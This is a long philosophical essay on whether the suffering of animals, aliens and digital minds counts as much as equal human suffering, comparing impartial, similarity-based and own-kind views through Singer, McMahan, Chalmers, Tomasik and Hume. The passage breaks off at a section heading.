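# The moral status of non-human minds: does suffering count regardless of resemblance to the human brain?

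## Moral status, suffering and the three ways resemblance could matter

Ethics and the philosophy of mind both address the moral status of non-human minds, that is, which beings other than humans matter morally and how much they matter compared with humans. Most of the literature is about animals, though some writers apply the same arguments to digital minds and imagined aliens.

Suppose a creature with a brain nothing like a human brain, or with no brain at all, can suffer. Some people think its suffering counts as much as the same suffering in a human. Others think it counts for less, either because the creature is unlike us or because it isn't one of us. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "matter", "sentient" and "suffer" are each used in more than one way.

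### The terms

A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. The philosopher David Chalmers gives this definition in *Sentience and Moral Status* and observes that, on the standard view, humans and dogs have moral status but cups do not. Someone who smashes a borrowed cup may wrong its owner, but not the cup itself.

Moral status may come in grades. A being has full moral status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do, and in the same way. It has partial moral status if it matters for its own sake to any extent. A stranger has full status, while a dog, on the standard view, has only partial status. Kicking a dog for fun is wrong because of what the kick does to the dog, yet most people would save the stranger's life before the dog's.

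The practical meaning of moral status depends on the moral theory. For a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, it means that a being's pleasures and pains count toward that total. Other philosophers usually mean something stronger by full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, its core is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for the benefit of others. Kant recognised no lesser degree, so in his view beings without reason had no moral status.

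Consciousness is subjective experience. A state is conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to smell coffee, and nothing it is like to make red blood cells in one's bone marrow, although the body does so all day. (Both examples come from the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Concept of Sentience*.)

Sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as a dog's pleasure in a scratch behind the ears. Philosophers call this good-or-bad quality valence. A creature could in principle be conscious without valence. Birch mentions a speculation by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka that the earliest nerve nets had only a contentless raw feeling, something like static on a television screen. If that feeling was neither good nor bad, the creature was not sentient in this sense. Some authors,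 though, use "sentience" for consciousness of any kind.

Suffering is experience that feels bad to the one who has it, whatever produces it. A toothache is suffering, and so is dread of the dentist. A football team that suffers a defeat does not, as a team, suffer in this sense.

The definition is deliberately broad because pain has two sides, a bodily sensation and a bad feeling, and one can occur without the other. A burnt hand produces both. Some people with sepsis report a terrible sense of impending doom that has no location in the body. Birch speculates that a badly injured shark might feel something similar, since the little evidence available suggests that sharks have damage receptors in the head but not elsewhere. So two creatures could suffer equally even if their experiences were otherwise nothing alike.

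Philosophers disagree about whether a being needs sentience, the capacity for experiences like pleasure and pain, to have moral status. Chalmers imagines conscious beings that think and pursue projects but never feel pleasure or pain, and he judges that killing one would be about as bad as killing a human. He is also confident that sentience is enough for moral status. For a being that suffers, the harder question is how much its suffering counts.

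### A human and an alien

Suppose a human and an alien are both in pain. The alien has no neurons, and its mind depends on some other material. The two pains are equally intense, long and unpleasant, and equally bad for the one who feels them. A bystander can relieve only one of the two. Should the bystander treat them as equally important?

The comparison works only if it excludes two other differences, personal ties and the size of the loss. A parent has a special reason to protect their own child, but the child next door has the same moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasons that come with moral status apply to every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian. And if a human loses far more by dying than a rabbit does, that alone could justify saving the human, even if both had the same status. So the bystander knows neither the human nor the alien,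 and both have the same amount to lose.

### What resemblance could be doing

People usually infer another creature's pain from its likeness to themselves. Early reviews of pain in invertebrates relied on this argument by analogy, according to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, which traces the research on crustaceans. Resemblance to the human brain serves as evidence here, since a creature with damage receptors, nerve pathways and a brain much like ours probably feels pain. The alien lacks this resemblance, so an observer has to find other evidence or stay unsure. If the alien does feel pain, the lack of this evidence doesn't make the pain less bad.

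Resemblance could also be part of what suffering is. Suppose that suffering just is a certain pattern of activity in neural tissue, in the way that water just is H₂O. Then the alien does not suffer, however loudly it screams, and the example describes something impossible. Suppose instead that suffering depends on what a system does, whatever its material. Then the example is in order. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, leans this way: he suggests that digital minds deserve concern provided they run the right algorithms. Animal biology alone does not settle the matter. As Magnus Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, points out, the link between suffering and particular genes and neural structures in animals does not show that nothing else could produce it. (He does take the link as evidence that simple systems, without even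 remote analogues of those structures, probably don't suffer.)

Resemblance could also be a reason to care more. Someone could grant that the alien suffers as badly as the human and still give its pain less weight because the alien is so unlike them. No discovery about how much the alien suffers would change this person's mind, because they already accept that its suffering is as bad as the human's.

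We can separate these three ways by imagining a scanner that measures, without error, how bad any creature's experience is. With such a scanner, nobody would need resemblance as evidence of suffering. If suffering partly consists in neural activity, the scanner would read zero for every creature without neurons. A person who weights pain by resemblance would agree that the alien's reading matched the human's and still give the alien's pain less weight.

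Now consider a remark that people make about real animals: fish matter less because their brains differ from ours.

The speaker may mean that the difference makes fish pain doubtful. That is a claim about evidence, and researchers have gathered a good deal of it. In *Fish welfare in a changing world*, Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026) describe damage receptors in some bony fish that respond much like those of mammals, and reactions to injury that weaken as the dose of painkiller rises. They also identify a region of the fish forebrain, the pallium, as the counterpart of the mammalian cortex. They concede that few of the pain studies have been replicated in other species. In 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers cautiously described conscious experience in fishes as "at least a realistic possibility" (Kristin Andrews, *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*).

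Or the speaker may mean that a fish brain is the wrong sort of thing to feel pain. The neuroscientist Brian Key (2016) comes close to this view in *Why fish do not feel pain*. He identifies the main structural features of the brain region he holds directly responsible for human pain, and concludes that fish lack the cell architecture, microcircuits and connections needed to feel it. His premise that structure determines function is weaker than the claim that pain is simply activity in a cortex, but both lead to the conclusion that fish have no pain to weigh. Antonio and Hanna Damasio replied that human feelings do not seem to depend exclusively on the cortex, so the lack of a humanlike cortex does not justify denying that animals have feelings.

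Someone who agrees with the Damasios can still make the remark. They may accept that fish feel pain but mean that the pain of a creature so unlike us counts for less, in which case the debate about the cortex doesn't affect their view.

### Suffering less and counting for less

The remark about fish could also mean that fish feel pain but only faintly. This is a claim about how much fish suffer, but it is easy to mistake for a claim about how much their suffering counts. In *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities distinguishes a creature's capacity for welfare (how well or badly its life can go) from its moral status (how much its welfare counts), and warns that many conversations that seem to be about status are really about capacity.

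A little arithmetic shows why the confusion can go unnoticed. Let *p* be the probability that a creature suffers at all, *s* how bad its suffering is if it does, and *w* the weight that each unit of its suffering receives. On a simple expected-value calculation, the importance of relieving the suffering is

*p* × *s* × *w*

The weight given to an injury can be calculated by multiplying the probability that the animal feels it, how bad the pain would be, and how much pain that bad counts morally. If all three are set at 1 for a human injury, people can give the same injury in a fish a weight of 0.1 for different reasons. A doubter thinks there is a one in ten chance that the fish feels it, but would count the pain in full (0.1 × 1 × 1). A second person is sure that the fish feels it, but only a tenth as badly (1 × 0.1 × 1). A discounter is sure that it hurts the fish just as much, but counts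 the pain at a tenth (1 × 1 × 0.1). All three would relieve one human before nine fish, and eleven fish before one human. Conclusive evidence that fish pain is as bad as ours would move the first two to 1, but the discounter would stay at 0.1, having already believed that the pain was equal.

With the human and the alien, *p* and *s* are the same on both sides by stipulation. Only *w* is left to argue about.

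Peter Singer, probably the best-known philosophical defender of animals, holds that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad whether humans or animals feel them. He also thinks that a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse, because the human anticipates more, remembers in more detail and better understands what is happening. This second claim is open to question. Rethink Priorities points out that understanding can also dull pain, since a patient knows why a procedure hurts and that it will end, while a dog at the vet knows neither. Less intelligent animals might even need stronger pain signals to learn from them.

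Shelly Kagan holds that a unit of welfare has more value when it belongs to a creature of higher moral status. Philosophers call this view hierarchical and Singer's view unitarian. Kagan asks readers to imagine a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches, and reports the intuition that relieving the human's pain matters more.

Harry Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, shares the intuition but denies that it supports hierarchy. He argues that a toothache also stops a person from enjoying friends, learning things and expressing themselves, so the human has more at stake than the pain. To set those other losses aside, he imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe. The human was doing nothing in particular, neither of them saw the pain coming, it fades quickly, and both forget it at once. Lloyd finds the two pains equally important. He admits that some hierarchical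 views are consistent with this judgment, such as one on which status matters only for harms above a certain severity. Intuitions about such a small harm may also be a poor guide to agony.

### The positions

On the impartial view, equal suffering counts equally, whoever or whatever suffers. On the similarity view, a being's suffering should count in proportion to how much the being resembles the one judging. On the own-kind view, members of a kind may give one another extra weight because they belong together. Critics often call a preference for one's own species speciesism. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s and Singer made it popular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*.

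Similarity and membership usually go together, so the last two views are easy to confuse. They differ on a human with a very unusual brain, whose pain could count for less on the similarity view but not on the own-kind view. Kagan's hierarchy differs from both because he ties status to the capacities for welfare and rational choice, so an alien with those capacities could have the same status as a human even without neurons.

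The choice of weights reflects a disagreement about whether suffering is bad in itself or only relative to someone who cares. The practical stakes are clearest when someone can prevent either the severe torture of aliens or a small pain in a human, but not both.

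## The view that suffering counts wherever it occurs

### Bentham's question and Singer's principle

Defenders of the impartial view often start from a footnote by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence* (1789), he lists other humans and other animals as the beings whose happiness a person can affect, and complains that the ancient jurists neglected animals so badly that the law treated them as things. In the footnote, he asks why animals' interests don't get as much attention as human ones, "allowance made for the difference in point of sensibility", and finds no reason.

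Bentham then writes that in many places the law still treated slaves as English law treated animals. The French, he says, had already recognised that black skin is no reason to leave a human being at a tormentor's mercy, and people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs, its hairy skin or its tail is an equally poor reason. He also rejects reason and speech as grounds for treating animals differently, since a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Even if it weren't, he thinks, that wouldn't matter, because what we should ask about animals isn't whether they can reason or talk but "Can they suffer?"

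Bentham held that equal suffering deserves equal attention. The same injury may therefore count for less in some creatures, because they may feel it less. He saw good reason to let people kill animals for food, since animals have none of our long dread of future misery and a butcher can kill them more quickly than nature would. But he saw no reason to let people torment them.

Peter Singer developed the footnote into an argument, first in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and again in its 2023 successor. He starts from equality among humans. People differ in strength, intelligence and almost every other measurable trait, so human equality can't depend on equal ability. According to *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*, Singer concludes that equality is an ethical principle and not a fact about people. The principle, called equal consideration of interests, is that we should give "equal weight in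 our moral deliberations to the like interests" of everyone our actions affect. An interest here is a stake in how things go. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Like interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
3. Racists break this rule, and that is what makes racism wrong: they give some people's interests less weight merely because of the group those people belong to.
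4. A species is also a group. Membership of it doesn't, by itself, make a pain any milder or shorter.
5. So it is wrong to give a pain less weight because of the sufferer's species.
6. The same goes for the sufferer's planet and for the material of its brain.

The comparison with racism supports the rule that like interests count equally. A *Study Guide* to *Animal Liberation* explains that Singer finds the same flaw in racism, sexism and speciesism. Anyone who rejects the rule needs another explanation of what is wrong with racism.

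There are other explanations of why racism is wrong. One is that racists are mistaken about the facts, because races don't differ in any way that matters, whereas humans and fish do. This makes the case against discrimination depend on findings about ability, but if left-handed people turned out to be worse at reasoning, nobody would conclude that their toothaches mattered less. A more serious alternative is that racists fail to respect people as persons, an explanation that wouldn't extend to non-persons. Defenders of the own-kind view also deny that species is as arbitrary as race.

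The rule also presupposes that suffering is bad from everyone's point of view, not only the sufferer's, as Thomas Nagel has argued about pain. The rule doesn't require equal treatment. For example, it doesn't require giving dogs the vote, since they lose nothing by not having it.

### E.T. and the species boundary

Animals make a poor test of whether people accept Singer's principle, because people eat them and wear their skins and so have a stake in the answer. In an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Singer describes asking his students whether scientists could permissibly have killed and dissected E.T., the friendly alien stranded on Earth in Steven Spielberg's 1982 film, for the sake of extremely interesting research. The students unanimously say no. Singer argues that they therefore already accept that moral concern extends beyond *Homo sapiens*.

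Singer admits that the E.T. example is only a first step. E.T. gets homesick, befriends a ten-year-old boy and has more compassion for other species than most humans do. A student might refuse to dissect him because he can suffer, because he is intelligent, or because he is so much like us. Most students would presumably still object if the scientists killed him painlessly, so pain can't be the whole explanation. An unappealing alien in severe pain, no more intelligent than a frog, would test the impartial view better, though Singer's students might be less likely to agree unanimously about it.

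Singer has a reply to anyone who thinks moral status depends on intelligence. Infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities would fail a demanding test of intelligence, but surely their interests count, whether or not they could ever develop higher abilities. Anyone who has rejected species as the boundary can't exempt them from the test just because they are human. He concludes that suffering is "equally bad, no matter what the species, or planetary origins" of the sufferer.

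Singer allows one discount, for uncertainty. The argument by analogy weakens the longer ago our ancestors parted from another creature's. The last ancestor we share with the octopus was a worm-like creature that lived 600 million years ago. With an alien we share none. (Even heavily discounted pains can add up to a great deal if there are enough small minds, which some critics hold against the view.)

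### The same mind in a different material

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky apply the comparison with racism to a mind's substrate, the physical material and structure in which it is realised. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) proposes a principle of substrate non-discrimination. Two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality (roughly, their minds do the same things) and the same conscious experience, and differ only in substrate. Bostrom put it more bluntly in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001): "Carbon-chauvinism is objectionable on the same grounds as racism." On this view, if two beings think, feel and act alike, a difference in substrate is no more reason to treat one of them worse than a difference in skin colour is.

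The principle leaves open whether a computer could be conscious. If silicon can't support pain, a silicon being and a human never have the same experience, and the principle doesn't apply to them. A companion principle holds that a being's origin doesn't affect its moral status. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend this to designed minds. They add that makers can still owe special duties to the minds they create, as parents do to their children.

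The principle of substrate non-discrimination is narrower than the impartial view, because it strictly applies only to a being that matches a human in everything but substrate. The alien is in as much pain as the human, but it may think in ways that no human could follow, in which case the two don't have the same functionality and the principle doesn't cover it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also describe, without rejecting it, a common view that sapience (self-awareness, responsiveness to reasons and the like) gives a being higher status than sentience alone. On this view, it is wrong to hurt a mouse, or any AI system that can feel pain, without a strong reason, but only a system that is also sapient in the way a normal adult is would have full human status. A person can therefore accept substrate non-discrimination and still give the alien's pain less weight, as long as the reason isn't its lack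 of neurons.

"Equal suffering" is also harder to define when minds are made of different materials. If a computer ran a copy of a human brain a thousand times faster than the original, the copy would live through about 17 minutes in one second of clock time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest, without arguing for it, that an experience's duration should be measured by how long it lasts for the mind having it. On that view, a pain lasting one second of clock time would be far worse for the copy than for the original.

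### Tomasik's copied brain

Brian Tomasik argues for much the same conclusion with a thought experiment. Doctors put you to sleep, scan your body, build an atom-for-atom copy of it and lay the copy on a table just like yours. When you wake up, you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy. Tomasik concludes that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were, without mirrors, brain scans or help from doctors. He calls this the Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability.

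This view is appealing. If the hospital had a rule that a copy's pain counts for half, you would hardly vote for it while lying on the table with your eyes closed, because you might be the copy.

The copy could then change a little at a time. Silicon chips could replace its neurons. Its memories could sit on a disk or tape, provided it could reach them fast enough. Its nerves could carry signals from a simulated world. If you would notice nothing at any stage, then by the criterion the final mind has the same moral weight as yours, however odd it looks from outside. Tomasik extends this to a program that stores the position of every particle in your body in a long list of numbers and keeps updating the list, though he admits he has some trouble accepting that case.

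Tomasik noticed that the criterion's weak point is the word "you". Consider a machine that picks each response from a giant table of everything you would say and do. It would output the claim that it couldn't tell itself apart from you. Tomasik doubts that the machine is conscious, and so doubts that it contains any "you" who could be mistaken. He could, he notes, paint "I feel indistinguishable from you" on a rock. We can apply the criterion only if we already know which systems contain a mind, which is what sceptics of silicon minds dispute.

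In July 2016 Tomasik added a longer critique and called the criterion "slightly inadequate". He now found it hard to define what it means to tell yourself apart from another mind. If it means making a true statement about what you run on, a Windows computer can do that by reporting that it isn't running a Mac operating system, but a person with severe aphasia, who can't produce language, may be unable to. Allowing a button press instead of a statement would still exclude someone who can't move. He also tried rewording the criterion as equal weight for every version of your brain, but that requires deciding how detailed a simulation must be to count as a version.

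Even a repaired criterion wouldn't cover the alien, or even your neighbour, since you can tell yourself apart from both. Tomasik notes that he could distinguish himself from a farmer in rural Mexico by checking whether he can do integral calculus, yet the farmer obviously matters. For other minds he proposes a Criterion of Conscious Feeling, under which a being counts if it can reflect, at least implicitly, on what it feels like to have its emotions. The value lies in the emotions themselves, so brains that differ only in unemotional ways matter equally. For example, whether someone has read the last Harry Potter book doesn't affect how much they matter, except through the feelings it gave them.

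An alien with feelings of this kind would count. But the Criterion of Conscious Feeling is closer to a statement of the impartial view than an argument for it. The copied brain example gives a good reason to ignore differences in material between versions of one person. Extending this reasoning to strangers requires Singer's principle, or something like it.

### Enough for moral status, or required for it?

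Bentham's question conflates the claim that the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status with the claim that it is required. Someone who says that a dog counts because it feels pain needs only the first claim, while someone who says that a tree doesn't count because it feels nothing needs the second. Singer comes close to holding both, since he calls the capacity for suffering and enjoyment "a prerequisite for having interests at all".

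Chalmers uses trolley cases to test whether moral status requires consciousness. The cases involve philosophical zombies, which are as much like humans as possible but have no experience. If a runaway trolley must hit either one conscious human or one zombie, he is sure that we should save the human. With five zombies, he would still save the human, a little less confidently. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies, he has no clear intuition. In practice he would kill the chicken, because he isn't certain that zombies don't matter. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that they matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand of them over one chicken. He concludes that consciousness matters a great deal, and more tentatively that moral status requires it.

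Chalmers describes conscious beings that pursue projects but never feel pleasure or pain, which he calls philosophical Vulcans. He says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five of them to save one human. If he is right, moral status does not require the capacity to suffer.

Chalmers supports this with the case of people whose joys and pains are all tiny. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see how losing the little feeling they have could make such a difference to their moral status. If they matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than excitable people, which he also finds monstrous.

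The philosopher David DeGrazia reaches the opposite verdict about a similar case. He imagines angels who do what is right but feel neither good when they succeed nor bad when they fail, and he concludes that they have nothing at stake. Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, thinks anyone who wants to keep the requirement should take this view. Chalmers answers that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other, so a Vulcan can want its projects to succeed without enjoying them. Shepherd finds both verdicts somewhat compelling, but warns that people who side with Chalmers may struggle to explain why consciousness should be required at all. If goals and intelligence give Vulcans their status, zombies could have goals and intelligence too.

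The impartial view does not depend on who is right about Vulcans, because it concerns beings that do suffer. But it requires more than the claim that the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status, which Chalmers firmly accepts. Someone could accept that claim and still count an alien's pain a tenth as much as the same pain in a human.

### McMahan's multiplier

The philosopher Jeff McMahan considers whether equally bad pains matter equally, whoever feels them. In *Suffering and Moral Status* (2021), he imagines "unconnected individuals", creatures that feel pleasure and pain but live entirely in the present, with no memories, desires, hopes or fears. He thinks it would make no difference if one of them vanished and an exact replica took over its pleasant experiences. He concludes that the creature doesn't matter in itself, although its pain does. He reserves "moral status" for beings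 that matter in themselves, so in his sense these creatures have none. He also finds it hard to believe that our reason to spare such a creature pain is as strong as our reason not to inflict an equally bad pain on a person.

If he is right, the reasons against causing suffering depend on the sufferer's status as well as on how bad the suffering is, and status may act as a multiplier. Suppose an unconnected individual's suffering has a badness of −100 and a person's −90. If only badness matters, a bystander should help the unconnected individual. But if a person's status doubles the weight of their suffering, it counts as −180, and the bystander should help the person.

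Shelly Kagan's hierarchy is similar, except that he gives persons a multiplier of 1 and lower beings fractions. McMahan prefers multipliers of 1 and above, so that nobody's pain counts for less than its actual badness, but he grants that Kagan could adopt the same scale. The choice of scale makes no difference when a bystander must choose between two sufferers, since only the ratio between the multipliers matters.

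Singer replies that "pain is pain". DeGrazia asks how intelligence or sensitivity could affect how much a given amount of pain matters. They can affect how bad a pain's consequences are, as Lloyd argued about the toothache, but the comparison is between pains whose consequences are equally bad.

McMahan finds this reply appealing. The worst physical pain he remembers came from kidney stones, and it often filled his whole consciousness. He thinks a dog or a chimpanzee could have an almost identical experience. Suppose a stranger can relieve either him or the animal, tosses a coin, and helps the animal. McMahan could complain that a fellow person should have favoured him, or that he was losing more because of the pain. He doubts that he could complain in good faith that the stranger had ignored his higher status.

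Yet McMahan is inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters somewhat less than a person's equal suffering, because of what he believes about killing. He imagines a 20-year-old who will die without an organ transplant. The surgeons could take the organ from a young pig with ten good years ahead of it, or from a dying patient who has a few days left and no family, and who refuses. The pig has more to lose, but McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill it, and he explains this by the patient's higher status. He argues that if status affects whether we may take away a good future, it would be strange if it didn't also affect whether we may inflict something bad in itself. Still, he can't believe that the animal's suffering matters much less, and he admits to an "uncomfortable sense that much remains to be understood".

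The step from killing to pain looks weak, and McMahan himself gives reason to doubt it. People think it just as wrong to murder a 50-year-old as a 30-year-old, although the 30-year-old loses far more, but they think it worse to cause twenty hours of agony than ten seconds. How wrong it is to cause pain depends heavily on the amount of pain, while how wrong a killing is doesn't depend much on the size of the loss. Perhaps the surgeons must spare the patient because he refused, in which case the example isn't evidence about pain. Intuitions about the unconnected individuals are also unreliable, because it is hard to imagine agony without dread or memory and keep believing that it is just as bad as one's own.

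Even if McMahan is right, his view does not make resemblance to the human brain matter, because he, like Kagan, ties status to psychological capacities and not to what a brain is made of. Any being without self-consciousness and rationality, whether alien or human, would get a lower multiplier than a person. McMahan acknowledges that a fully graded scale of status is incompatible with widely held ideals of human equality.

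### Personhood

Some philosophers think focusing on suffering sets the bar too low. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask what would make an AI system our equal, and take their answer from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. Rawls counts someone as a free and equal member of society if they have two "moral powers". The first is a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which is a view of what is worth doing in life. The powers need only reach the minimum required for full cooperation, so people who exceed the minimum by different amounts are still equals.

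Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system with no experiences could in principle be a person, though they don't believe any current system is one. Sentience, by contrast, may entitle a being to only marginal consideration. They note that hardly anyone disputes that pigs are sentient, yet this has done little to improve how pigs are treated. In their view, human dignity depends on our higher faculties and not on "the qualities we share with shrimp".

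This directly challenges the view that moral status requires sentience. It goes further than the Vulcan case, since a person without experiences would be more like one of Chalmers's zombies. It also counts against the idea that all we owe one another is less pain and more pleasure. The remark about pigs is weaker because it concerns how people treat pigs, not what pigs are owed.

The objection has much less force against the claim that equal pains count equally. Rawls was asking who should share, as an equal, in a system of political cooperation. A being that can't grasp fair terms has no use for a vote, but it can feel pain without a sense of justice. A newborn baby has neither moral power yet, and few people would say that its pain matters less than its parents' pain. This doesn't seem to depend on the baby developing the powers later, since no decent doctor would withhold painkillers from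 a baby because a fatal illness meant it never would.

A defender of sentience could also try to derive the rights of persons from the interests of beings that feel. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar anticipate this argument and reply that anyone who feels the need to make it has already conceded their point that persons deserve more than concern for their feelings. Supporters of the impartial view, who hold that equal suffering counts equally, can agree, because they needn't hold that only suffering counts.

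Someone might still insist that when two pains are equal, persons should come first. That would be McMahan's multiplier again, based on Rawls's moral powers. An alien that kept its agreements and had plans for its life would qualify as surely as a human does.

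## The view that concern should follow similarity to oneself

### Hume on resemblance

People usually feel more for beings that are like them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain why in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He used "sympathy" to mean the process by which one person's feeling passes to another, and he thought resemblance made it stronger.

In Hume's account of sympathy, when you see a man burn his hand, you infer from his face and his cry that he is in pain. At first you have only an idea of his pain, which is faint compared with pain itself. But you are always vividly aware of yourself, and your mind passes some of that vividness on to whatever it connects with you. The closer the connection, the livelier the idea, until it turns into an unpleasant feeling of your own. Being near the man, being related to him and resembling him all strengthen the connection.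 Hume thought that all humans are alike enough in body and mind to sympathise with one another, and that a shared character, country or language makes sympathy easier still.

Hume saw sympathy at work "thro' the whole animal creation". But if his account of sympathy is right, it should work less well on a creature that has less in common with us. An octopus in pain has no face we can read, and we might not recognise any sign of pain in an alien.

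All this describes how people feel, whereas the similarity view is about how much weight a being's suffering *should* get. Hume didn't simply endorse the variation he described, which was a problem for his theory. If moral judgments come from sympathy, and we sympathise more with our countrymen than with foreigners, our judgments ought to vary in the same way. Yet people approve of the same qualities in China as in England. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later part of the *Treatise*, Hume answers that we judge from "steady and general points of view" and not from our own position.

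Hume thought that we correct our moral judgments for our distance from the people we judge, as we do with judgments of beauty. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't conclude that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a hard-working servant may inspire more affection than Marcus Brutus, the Roman statesman, but we don't call the servant more admirable, because we know that we would admire Brutus more if we were as close to him as we are to the servant. Hume thought we need this correction in order to talk to one another at all, since each person's position is different and keeps changing.

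The correction Hume describes comes close to removing the effect of resemblance from our judgments about humans, but it only moderates the effect in our feelings. According to Hume, when we praise or blame someone, we ignore whether the people affected are countrymen or foreigners, so we judge torturing a foreigner to be as cruel as torturing a neighbour. But he admits that we sometimes correct only our language, and that our passions "do not readily follow" our judgment.

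Hume's correction for distance is harder to apply to an octopus or an alien. You can imagine standing next to Brutus, but imagining yourself closer to an octopus doesn't make it more like you, and if you imagine it with a humanlike mind, you are no longer imagining the octopus. We also can't assume that Hume's general point of view involves sympathising equally with everything. *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (Sayre-McCord, 2009) argues against reading it as the view of a perfectly informed and impartial spectator. In the *Treatise*, we usually take up the general point of view by sympathising with the people who have dealings with the person we are judging, and that group rarely includes octopuses.

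Still, Hume's reason for the correction applies to any mind that can argue with us, however unlike ours it is. If humans and aliens each gave their own pains extra weight because of resemblance, they would contradict each other whenever they discussed whom to help. Hume might have doubted that they could find a shared point of view. He worried in a letter of 1740 that a morality based on sentiment "regards only human Nature & human Life", since we have no experience of what superior beings feel. His reasoning also doesn't cover creatures that can't argue, though it is hard to see why that inability should make their pain matter less. So Hume plausibly explains why we care more about beings that resemble us, but he does little to justify it.

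### Pointing at our own minds

The modern case for the similarity view starts from how we learn what suffering is. Rob Bensinger and Brian Tomasik argued about it in the comments on Bensinger's post *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (2021) on the forum LessWrong.

Neither of them thinks that consciousness is something extra beyond what a brain does. Bensinger calls himself an illusionist, meaning he thinks consciousness only seems to have features that science couldn't explain. If views like this are right, we could know everything that goes on inside a strange creature and still have to decide whether to call some of it suffering. Someone would therefore have to decide what the scanner should count before it could measure how bad any creature's experience is. Resemblance to us may help settle what suffering is, and this blurs the line between "it doesn't suffer" and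 "it suffers but counts for less".

You know what suffering is from having suffered, so when you call it bad, you are in effect pointing at something in your own head. But it is ambiguous which other minds you mean to include. Tomasik compares this to someone who points at a piston steam engine and says that they love that thing. They might mean this particular engine, piston steam engines, engines of any kind, or mechanical devices in general, with a preference for the ones most like this one. Someone who points at their own mind could likewise mean only their own mind, all human minds, animal minds too, or anything that works even remotely like a mind.

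Tomasik had brought up the steam engine to question how narrowly Bensinger generalised, but Bensinger adopted the example. He replied that a piston steam engine has no perfectly sharp boundary, yet it is a fairly specific machine whose parts have to work together. Removing the piston stops the engine rather than making it run slightly worse. He expects consciousness to be similar, with jumps at the points where the machine starts to work.

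Bensinger expects the class to be narrow because he thinks ignorance makes things look alike. A woman obsessed with piston steam engines who has no idea how they work might easily conclude that every machine is one to some degree. If she then learned how they work, she would keep finding parts that other machines lack. Bensinger thinks we are just as ignorant about consciousness, so we shouldn't trust our impression that it declines smoothly from humans through chickens to rocks. He puts the chance that chickens have the relevant kind of mind between 10% and 40%.

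Tomasik expects a gradual decline. Humans notice and report their own mental states in complicated ways, and other animals may do something similar but simpler. He compares this to communication. Human language is far more elaborate than anything other animals use, yet we don't conclude that only humans communicate. He therefore asks why we should care about the particular algorithms in human brains rather than the more general thing they do.

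Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, suggested that "conscious" might be a concept like "table", where each feature adds a little and none is essential. Bensinger preferred to compare consciousness to an overcomplicated machine designed by a committee of bad engineers, which would still work without some of its parts but needs many of the others.

Bensinger has a good point about ignorance, but it doesn't justify limiting concern to a narrow class of minds. We can say that a steam engine without a piston doesn't work because we know what steam engines are for. To say the same of a chicken's mind, we would need to know what a mind must do to matter. The obvious answer is that it must be able to feel pain, and whether chickens can feel pain is the question in dispute.

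Bensinger also describes an argument against his own view. The argument is that our values evolved without any understanding of consciousness, so we probably came to care about simpler features that tend to accompany it, and other creatures may share those features. He replies that these features are only clues that help us find minds like ours, and that we care about the minds themselves. That could be true, but it is a guess about what we would value if we understood ourselves much better, and Barnett doubted that people would all end up valuing the same things.

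Five years earlier, Tomasik had disagreed with Luke Muehlhauser, an analyst at a grant-making organisation, about much the same thing. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), Tomasik pictures each concept as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the closer a thing lies to that point, the better it fits the concept. Since nothing is infinitely far away, everything fits every concept at least a little. A turtle might fit "mammal" to a degree of 0.1%, and an electron "conscious" to a degree of 0.01%.

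Muehlhauser answered with an example about architecture. Suppose someone loves contemporary brutalist buildings in Ukraine. Sea slugs are only finitely different from such buildings, but that gives this person no reason to be even slightly fond of sea slugs. Vinding makes a similar point about wanting to go to a concert in order to post about it online. Nobody supposes that electrons have a faint version of that desire, so why suppose that they suffer faintly? (He grants that suffering is a much broader category.)

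Tomasik replied that such tiny degrees of fit would matter only when the numbers were enormous. But that assumes they matter at all, which the sea slugs give us reason to doubt. His comparison with communication is a better argument for a gradual decline. It gives some support to counting chickens and perhaps insects, which may do a simpler version of what we do, but it doesn't support counting electrons.

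### Three weight functions

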